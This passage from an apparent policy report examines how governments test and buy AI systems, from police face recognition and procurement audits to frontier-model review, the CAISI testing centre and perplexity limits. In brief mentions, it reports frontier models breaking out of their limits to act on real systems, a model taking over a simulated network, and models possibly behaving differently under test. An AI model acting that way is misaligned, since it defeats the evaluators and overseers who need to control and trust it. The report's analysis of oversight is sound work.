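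Grother and colleagues warned owners about this in 2019 and advised them to test their own algorithm on their own images. A police force in England later ran into problems after relying on somebody else's test.

### A threshold borrowed from another product

Essex Police used live face recognition, in which cameras compare people walking past with a watchlist. The force said it would set the similarity threshold at 0.6 or above so that false positives would be spread fairly across groups. Big Brother Watch noticed that this number came from a test of NEC software, which two other forces used, whereas Essex had bought its software from Corsight. Each developer defines its own similarity scale, so a threshold that is fair on NEC's scale may not be fair on Corsight's. Essex Police (2026) lists, among its evidence, test results that the supplier provided during procurement.

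The force had also reported only one false alert in more than 383,000 match attempts, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Almost nobody who walks past a camera is on the watchlist, so this was good evidence that the system rarely flagged people who were not on it. The figure did not measure how many wanted people the system missed.

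To find that out, the force let University of Cambridge researchers test the system with paid actors in the first half of 2025. At the force's threshold, the system identified 50.7 percent of those on the watchlist. Britain's National Physical Laboratory later tested Corsight's software on a standard dataset at the same threshold, and it identified 89 percent. The trial with actors was presumably closer to ordinary police use, though the two tests may also have used different versions of the software. When the laboratory increased the watchlist from 1,800 images to 18,000, false alerts rose tenfold, from one in 57,000 to one in 5,700.

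The Cambridge researchers also found that the system was more likely to identify Black participants correctly than participants from other ethnic groups. NIST's study concerned a different problem, false matches. In Essex, a wanted Black person was more likely to be caught than a wanted white person. The laboratory's later test found a gap in the same direction, 94 percent for Black men and 86 percent for white men, but its differences between groups were not statistically significant.

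Essex last used the cameras on 26 August 2025. The data protection regulator, the ICO, revealed the pause in March 2026, in an audit and in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), which says the force had identified potential accuracy and bias risks. Wilding and Booth attribute the pause to the study in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. By 20 March the force was set to resume after revising its policies and updating the software, according to Big Brother Watch's *BBC* (2026). The force seems to have changed its decision within months of the trial because researchers had tested its own system at its own settings.

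### The Pentagon's testing office

Congress created a similar safeguard for weapons in 1983, when it set up the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Lawmakers suspected that the armed forces were buying weapons that did not work as promised. By law, an operational test must take place in the field, so a computer simulation alone doesn't count. The Army, Navy and Air Force run the tests, but for major programmes the office approves the test plan beforehand and reports to the defence secretary and Congress before full production begins. The law largely bars the manufacturer's employees from taking part in the test.

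These rules address several causes of overestimates because the seller can't choose the conditions or supply expert operators. But the office can only report what it finds, not stop a purchase or make a service fix a fault. Operational tests had shown before 2003 that Patriot misclassified aircraft, but the Army neither fully fixed the problem nor taught its crews about it.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational testing office by about half, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He said a review had found redundant work that the law didn't require and that slowed the delivery of new weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

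There is a reasonable case for changing how the office works. Each service already has its own test organisation, and a large test near the end of development finds faults when they are expensive to fix. Such a test also suits software poorly, because an update the next month may change the results. Critics answered that a service's own testers work for the leaders who want the weapon. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, warned that such a small staff might be unable to oversee critical programmes.

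The critics have the stronger argument on AI. Frequent updates are a reason to test more often, which is hard with half the staff. The saving is also small, about 0.2 percent of the Pentagon's annual spending on equipment. If a bad system gets through because of the cuts, the mistake may take longer to discover because fewer independent testers will be looking for it.

### What suppliers write about their own products

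Most agencies have no testing office and depend on what suppliers tell them. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American state and local governments, tried to improve this information with a standard form, the AI FactSheet. Suppliers answer 23 open-ended questions on topics such as training data and performance. More than 300 public bodies have used the form.

Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing*, scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people who wrote or used them. Suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for, and 16 of the 39 got the top score for this. They were much less forthcoming about how well it worked:

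- 21 of the 39 gave no performance results. Of these, 18 mentioned a measure such as accuracy but gave no number.
- 22 of the 39 got the lowest score for describing their training data. One supplier wrote only that it had used "tens of thousands of images".
- None of those that did report results had used a public dataset, so a buyer couldn't compare products.

One supplier claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test data. Another, asked about performance, said its product cut the time needed to write a report by 70 to 90 percent, which doesn't show whether the reports were good.

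The interviews help explain the gaps. The coalition publishes many of the forms in a searchable registry, so suppliers treated them partly as advertisements. They also feared competitors would read them, either there or through public records requests. Many suppliers had built their product on another company's model, so they didn't know what data it was trained on. Making the form compulsory would do little about this last problem.

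Thirty-nine forms from one coalition are a small sample, and the researchers had worked with the coalition as volunteers. The forms' scores also measure how much suppliers disclosed, not whether the products worked. A supplier that leaves a question blank may have good results that it would share in private. Kuehnert and colleagues therefore recommend using the form to start a conversation, then adding independent audits, pilots or tests. Their interviews don't show that a FactSheet ever stopped a bad purchase, and FactSheets probably rarely did, because the forms leave out most of what a buyer would need to know.

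### What auditors found in 13 purchases

Congress's auditor, GAO, reviewed 13 AI purchases in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The buyers were the Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs departments and the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government. GAO chose the purchases for variety, so its findings can't show how common any problem is across all agencies, but officials at all four agencies described similar problems.

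Some agencies had too few technical experts. Officials at Veterans Affairs who were buying software to help assess benefit claims said they struggled to decide how to compare bidders because they lacked technical staff. The cybersecurity agency reported delays for a similar reason. An agency without enough technical staff has to rely more on the seller, even if the seller provides complete information.

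Testing was also difficult. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used an existing contract to get a planning tool quickly, then found that the contract didn't let it require further testing after the award. The Pentagon first funded Maven without well-defined requirements, which made it hard to hold suppliers to account. Maven's managers later gave several companies small contracts so that they could test the products before committing to larger ones, and began adding performance requirements to new contracts.

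The auditors complained mainly that agencies did not systematically record what they had learned. Veterans Affairs tried SoKat, a program that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts. The department dropped it in January 2023, before full use, because it judged that the program didn't improve on existing tools enough to justify the cost. Officials recorded no lessons from this apparent correction, even though the department had several other AI projects for preventing suicide. Those teams could repeat the mistake, or reject a better program because they had heard only that "AI didn't work".

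FEMA made a similar omission with software that assesses disaster damage from aerial images. Staff noticed that the model struggled to tell types of dwelling apart, and they expected it to do worse in regions unlike those in its training images. They didn't document either concern, and FEMA renewed the contract for a year. The agency had retired the software by February 2026.

Federal purchasing rules already cover much of this. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, M-25-22, tells federal agencies to:

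- assemble a team with technical, legal and other expertise
- research the market before buying
- include contract terms on data, intellectual property, privacy and dependence on one supplier
- get an official's approval before using the system, and monitor it afterwards.

The rules are weaker on testing before purchase. According to GAO's summary, agencies "are encouraged" to do it, although "high-impact" systems, such as those that largely determine decisions about people's rights or safety, need additional testing. For independent evaluations, the memorandum calls for data that the supplier can't see and that match real use as closely as possible. This combines the strength of NIST's method with what the Essex trial added. An agency that followed this advice for every purchase would avoid many of the mistakes described so far, but the test is optional for most purchases.

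The memorandum also says agencies should share what they learn through a common online library. But none of the four agencies had a policy requiring staff to collect lessons. All four accepted GAO's recommendation to create one, and Homeland Security planned to do so by July 2026.

### Do officials change their minds when briefed?

A test result has to reach the person who makes the decision, often as a short briefing. Economists have run experiments on how officials respond to evidence, but none concerned AI, so they are only a rough guide.

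In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023), Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville gave policymakers and other development professionals the results of studies of aid programmes. Participants changed their estimates more when results were better than they expected than when they were worse. They also paid too little attention to how uncertain the results were. Neglecting uncertainty would also matter when judging AI tests. A program that gets 18 of 20 test cases right and one that gets 1,800 of 2,000 right both score 90 percent, but the margin of error is roughly 13 percentage points for the first and 1.3 for the second.

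If officials treat news about AI in the same way, they will accept evidence that a system they bought works better than expected more quickly than evidence that it doesn't work. The prediction is less clear for a dangerous ability such as hacking, where a high score is bad news. Officials responded quickly to Mythos in April 2026, so they evidently aren't always slow to accept bad news.

Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira and colleagues ran experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities for *How Research Affects Policy* (2021). Mayors were willing to pay for research findings, gave more weight to larger studies and changed their beliefs after learning the results. This is more encouraging than Vivalt and Coville's experiments, in which participants neglected uncertainty, perhaps because a margin of error is harder to understand than a sample size. In a second experiment, telling mayors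 that reminder letters increase tax payments made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send the letters.

This is rare evidence that a briefing changed policy as well as opinion. But a reminder letter is cheap and simple, and sending one embarrasses nobody. Cancelling a $33 million contract means admitting a mistake and perhaps facing a dispute with the supplier. The result therefore probably applies better to an agency considering a proven, inexpensive tool than to one that has to abandon a failed system.

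The way a programme is presented also affects how officials value it. In *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (2024), Mattie Toma and Elizabeth Bell asked US government officials to value programmes that differed in features such as how many people they helped. At the sensitivity they measured, doubling a programme's impact would raise its valuation by only about 26 percent. Either showing two programmes side by side or converting the total cost into a yearly cost per person affected would raise that to about 44 percent.

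Both aids are easy to adapt. A briefing on AI could put the machine's error rate beside that of the staff who do the work now, which the Air Force failed to do when it described its second trial of AI planners. It could also replace "5 percent false alarms" with the number of honest people the agency would accuse each year. But a clear briefing can't make up for a bad test, and Toma and Bell measured valuations in a survey, so their results don't show that officials would make different purchases.

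### How long each correction took

The quickest corrections came from people who could check individual outputs against something reliable, or from owners who tested a system before relying on it. Lawyers exposed the two judges' faulty orders within weeks, because anyone can look up a citation. The British government found GOV.UK Chat's errors before the public could use it. Courts and auditors were slower, partly because they usually start work after someone has complained, but they could demand records that outsiders couldn't get.

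Finding a system's errors often took much less time than acting on them. Journalists exposed the errors of New York's chatbot about six months after its launch, and the city took almost two more years to shut it down. Rigorous academic studies of sentencing scores came long after governments bought the scores, and there is little sign that the studies changed those decisions. More measurement alone would not have shortened these delays much. An agency could shorten them by deciding before launch what error rate would make it stop using the system, and who would have to act.

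The table counts from the first use or funding of a system unless it gives another starting point. Some dates are approximate, and a correction may be partial.

| Case | Time to correction | Who made it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, overestimate | 10 years from the 1956 grant | Committee set up by the funding agencies | Most US funding ended |
| Translation, underestimate | 4 years at the Air Force, about 20 elsewhere | Air Force, then other users | Air Force adopted Systran |
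| Patriot's 1991 success rate | 18 months from the first claims | Congress's auditors and researchers | Army lowered its claims |
| Trust in Patriot's automation | About 20 years | Commanders and investigators, after two shootings | Launch orders, then some training |
| Lavender | None established | Nobody independent | Unknown |
| COMPAS in Wisconsin | 4 years | State supreme court | Written cautions, but use continued |
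| Virginia's sentencing scores | 17 years | Academic researchers | No known change |
| PATTERN | 3 years from the law | Justice Department | Corrected version |
| MiDAS | 22 months | Agency director, after a lawsuit | Automatic fraud findings stopped |
| Robodebt | 4 years 4 months | Federal Court | Scheme ended |
| ShotSpotter in Chicago | 3 years to the audit, 6 to the end | Inspector general, then a new mayor | Service ended |
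| Face recognition in Essex | At least 10 months | Police force, after a university trial | Temporary pause |
| SoKat | Before full use | Veterans Affairs | Program dropped |
| Copilot's 26 minutes | 2 months from publication | One participating department | No known change |
| GOV.UK Chat | Before public release | Government Digital Service | Release delayed for more testing |
| New York's chatbot | 6 months to exposure, over 2 years to the end | Journalists, then a new mayor | Service ended |
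| Veterans' contracts | A few months | Journalists | Unclear |
| Faulty court orders | Weeks | Lawyers in the cases | Orders withdrawn |
| Weather models | About 18 months from the first strong result | ECMWF's own live tests | ECMWF built its own model |
| Frontier AI and hacking | 8 months from the advisers' 2025 statements | Anthropic's briefings and British tests | Voluntary reviews before release |

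## Can governments now judge frontier AI accurately?

Governments can measure some abilities of a frontier model quite well once they have access to it, but the developer usually decides when they get access. Britain's AI Security Institute published its tests of Mythos within days of Anthropic's announcement in April 2026. The US government has since written a review process that it keeps secret, while its testing centre has lost two directors and stopped publishing reports.

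### What companies choose to tell

The developer is the first to know what a new model can do. Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos before the public heard of it, and the British tests broadly supported the company's warning. If Anthropic had told officials less, they might not have realized that it had left anything out.

In July and August 2026, reports emerged that frontier models had broken out of their limits and acted against real computer systems. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, point out that the disclosures varied a lot in detail and rigour. After OpenAI published its account of one incident, members of a House subcommittee asked the company for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general told it to preserve its records. Both groups had to ask OpenAI for the evidence to check its account.

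Some states now require developers to report safety incidents. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) says that California gives large developers 15 days to report an incident, and that from January 2027 New York will give them 72 hours. These reports are less useful for judging a dangerous model that hasn't yet caused an incident. At the federal level, President Trump asked leading companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, says his administration has not explained how it will monitor the companies.

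### A review that outsiders can't check

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June after the alarm over Mythos, gave agencies until 1 August to design a review of new models. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House also refused to disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

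Some of the framework's contents are known from the order and from people who attended a White House meeting on 4 August, where more than ten companies reviewed the framework. One of the fuller accounts is Gao (2026), *White House Convenes AI Giants Behind Closed Doors*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The framework keeps the order's classified hacking test and 30 days of early access. The score that triggers a review is also secret. The framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

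Keeping the test secret is reasonable. NIST also hides its face photographs from developers, but it publishes its methods and results. Here the government publishes neither, so outside experts can't check whether the test is too easy or measures the wrong skill.

The director of the National Security Agency decides which models meet the standard and also helps set it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this leaves nobody outside the process to catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. But they would be less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency, would choose them.

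The exemption for open-weight models is harder to defend on safety grounds. A company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but it can't recall copies of an open model that people have downloaded, so a review before release matters more for open models. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, which oppose early restrictions on open models, argue that these models improve cyber defence and prevent a few closed companies from dominating the market. Those may be good reasons to allow their release, but they don't justify releasing them without first checking what they can do. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, so an ability that triggers a review of a closed American model this winter could be free to download by next summer.

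The review may also be less voluntary than the order says. Gao writes that in late June OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners at the government's request, and that officials approved access case by case. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's CSET, told Yicai that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. Such pressure gets officials access they might not get by asking. But it could make companies less candid, because a developer that expects an alarming result to delay its sales has a reason not to look for one. I know of no evidence that a company has done this.

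Conner notes that it is also unclear whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's institute could lose early access to American models. That would also hurt Americans, because the institute has published results while their own government has not.

### Is the American testing centre independent?

The Commerce Department's testing centre has changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. ABC News puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

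The department hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Since then, the head of the parent institute has also been the centre's acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on AI systems.

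In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports the White House's explanation that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI. About six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited the science adviser and the cyber director to help manage the centre. In November two former government officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

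Critics worry that the White House could soften or suppress CAISI's findings to please the AI industry. Others think closer ties to the White House could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. When the Associated Press asked about CAISI, the White House didn't answer its specific questions, but said that Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers and would ensure continued American leadership.

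Test results are useless unless they reach someone who can act on them, a problem Patriot's testers had before 2003. Reporting to the White House can help with this, but the White House has promised American leadership in AI, so an evaluator that reports to it is partly judged by the success of the products it tests. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISI finding, but because the centre has stopped publishing, outsiders probably couldn't tell if someone had. Publishing results on a fixed schedule would answer much of the criticism, whoever the staff report to.

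### Which earlier mistakes could happen again?

An accurate result can mislead officials if they rely on it for too long. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that people were paid to do, and measures how often the agents' work is judged at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5 percent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2.

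That is about four doublings in a little over a year, or roughly one every three months. The score can't keep rising at that rate, because two more doublings would take it past 100 percent. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions took about ten months to publish its Copilot trial. If the index had risen at a steady rate, a score of 2.5 percent would have passed 20 percent in that time. Anthropic's table lists both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 21 percent. An official who had tested either of those models instead would have concluded that AI could do half as many of the projects.

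A tester can also underestimate a model by making too few attempts. In the British institute's simulated attack, Mythos took over the whole network in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 30 percent, a tester who could afford only one attempt would have a 70 percent chance of seeing it fail, and might report that the model can't take over a network. Nine attempts would reduce the chance of seeing no success to about 4 percent (0.7 to the ninth power). Real attackers can keep trying, so testers need to as well, and each attempt takes money and staff time. CAISI's small budget therefore affects the accuracy of its results as well as the number of models it can test.

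Benchmarks can also make a model look more useful than it is. A model that gets 95 percent of single steps right would complete only about 60 percent of ten-step benefit claims without a mistake, if its errors are independent. Similarly, a number-plate reader scored on single characters gets a smaller share of whole plates right than its score suggests. The Remote Labor Index avoids this problem by judging finished projects, but freelance design jobs differ from benefit claims, so a department would have to run its own trial to find out how well a model handles claims.

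Officials who judge AI by the products on sale will also tend to be out of date, even if every published test is correct. Developers use new models internally before they sell them, while the executive order deals with access before release. Dario Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic would, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI. Anthropic could then be using a model the public has never seen to help build its successor.

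Models may also behave differently when they are being tested from how they behave in ordinary use.

### Could one number measure capability?

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about a measure that might give officials earlier warning. A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next in a text (strictly, to every fragment of a word). Perplexity summarises how well it predicted the words that did come next. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to those n words, perplexity is:

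(1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

If a model gave one correct word a probability of 1/2 and another 1/8, its perplexity over the two words would be the square root of 16, or 4. This is the same average uncertainty as in a choice among four equally likely words. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability. A company could pass each limit only after showing it had adequate safeguards. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

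OpenAI had published its own record on this measure eight days earlier, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, using its internal code as the text to predict. METR used these data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that loss (the logarithm of perplexity) had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. An official who tracked this figure would have had reason to expect stronger models before they went on sale. A developer can calculate perplexity while still training a model, without giving the model tools or hiring experts to judge its work.

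Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. This can make it much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting text. Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, since the limit wouldn't capture the gains.

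His other objection was that companies could easily game the measure. The score depends on which text the model has to predict, so a company could stay within a limit by, for instance, leaving similar text out of the training data. The model would then look weaker than it is. Officials used to sellers' exaggerations would have to watch for companies understating what their models can do.

These are strong objections to using perplexity as a legal or contractual limit. They matter less if officials use it as an alarm and start testing a model for particular dangers when its score suddenly improves. A minister can't learn from even an honest perplexity score whether a model could break into a hospital's network. Neither company is neutral, because both would be bound by any limit they agreed on.

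### What officials say they believe

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed people who work or have worked on US national security for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. They invited 350 people between 30 April and 15 July 2026, and 111 completed the survey. Of these, 87 percent were current or former US government employees, with a median of ten years' service. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired generals.

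Many respondents who wrote comments thought their colleagues underestimated how fast AI was improving. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others saw mistakes in both directions. One said leaders overestimate what AI can do now and in the near future but underestimate how hard it is to build it into military equipment. Respondents also complained that the government had no independent way to test AI systems and so had to rely on companies' claims about them. These comments are opinions about what colleagues believe rather than measurements of it, but they come from people who have sat in the meetings.

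The respondents disagreed widely about how likely AI was to be operating outside human control within ten years. Their median estimate was 33 percent, and the middle half of the estimates ranged from 15 to 75 percent. They also split evenly, at 39 percent each, on whether reliable warning signs would come before an AI system as capable as a person in every field.

The Institute for Security and Technology misreported one of these results in its press release for the survey. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) says that "33% expected" AI to escape human control within ten years, but according to the full report, half of the respondents gave this a chance of 33 percent or more. An official who read only the press release would misunderstand what other officials think.

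The report also says that 61 percent of respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they thought society should accept. This figure needs similar care because only 56 people gave usable answers about both the risk and the acceptable level, so 61 percent is about 34 people. It includes the 16 percent whose two answers fell in the same range.

The researchers also found respondents through their professional networks and asked them to suggest others, and they acknowledge that the survey probably overrepresents people who already see AI as an important issue. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligent AI until it can be made safely, supported the work. Adding more respondents chosen in the same way would not remove the bias, although the foreword suggests that the number of respondents guards against it. The survey closed before the incidents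 of July and August became public, so opinions may have changed since. It is good evidence that experienced officials disagree and feel unable to check companies' claims, but weak evidence of what the average official believes, and no evidence of whose forecasts are right.

Respondents also differed on how much risk of catastrophe society should accept for the benefits of leading in AI. About 35 percent chose a limit below 1 percent, 26 percent chose 5 percent or higher, and 24 percent were too uncertain to choose. Officials who agree about what a model can do may therefore still disagree about whether to release it.

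### When is a 20 percent chance enough to act?

Suppose officials think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model is dangerous. They can allow its release now or delay it until the developer has added safeguards. A delay costs the economy $100 million. Releasing a dangerous model without safeguards causes $1,000 million of damage, and the safeguards would prevent all of it. (All these figures are invented.)

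| Choice | Cost if the model is harmless | Cost if it is dangerous | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | $0 | $1,000 million | $200 million |
| Delay | $100 million | $100 million | $100 million |

The officials should delay, even though the model is probably harmless. Delay is the cheaper choice whenever the chance of danger exceeds the cost of delay divided by the damage that delay would prevent, which here is 100 / 1,000, or 10 percent.

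Suppose the evidence supports 20 percent, but the officials test the model badly and believe 5 percent. They will release it at an expected cost of $200 million, when delaying it would have cost $100 million, so the mistake wastes $100 million on average. If they believe 20 percent when the evidence supports 5, they will delay the model at a cost of $100 million, when releasing it had an expected cost of $50 million, so the mistake wastes $50 million on average. But if they believe 40 percent when the evidence supports 20, they will delay either way, and the mistake costs nothing. Officials need a precise probability only when it is close to the point where their decision would change.

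The probability above which officials should delay depends on the costs. If a dangerous model would cause only $300 million of damage, officials should delay only if the chance of danger is above 33 percent, so a 20 percent chance would not be enough. If the damage is $1 billion but safeguards prevent only half of it, the two choices cost the same at 20 percent. Some harms, such as a large loss of life, are hard to put in dollars, and a government may reasonably pay more to avoid them than this calculation suggests.

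Officials could also pay for a test. Suppose it costs $10 million, catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless ones. Out of 100 models like this one, 20 are dangerous. The test flags 18 of those and 8 of the 80 harmless ones, and officials delay all 26. Only 2 of the 74 that pass are dangerous, or about 3 percent, so officials can release all 74. The average cost per model, including the test, the delays and the damage from the 2 missed models, is $56 million, much less than the cost of delaying all 100.

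A weaker test that catches half of the 20 dangerous models would leave 10 among the 82 that pass, or about 12 percent, still above the 10 percent threshold. Officials who trusted that result and released those models would face an average cost of $128 million per model, more than if they had skipped the test and delayed every model.
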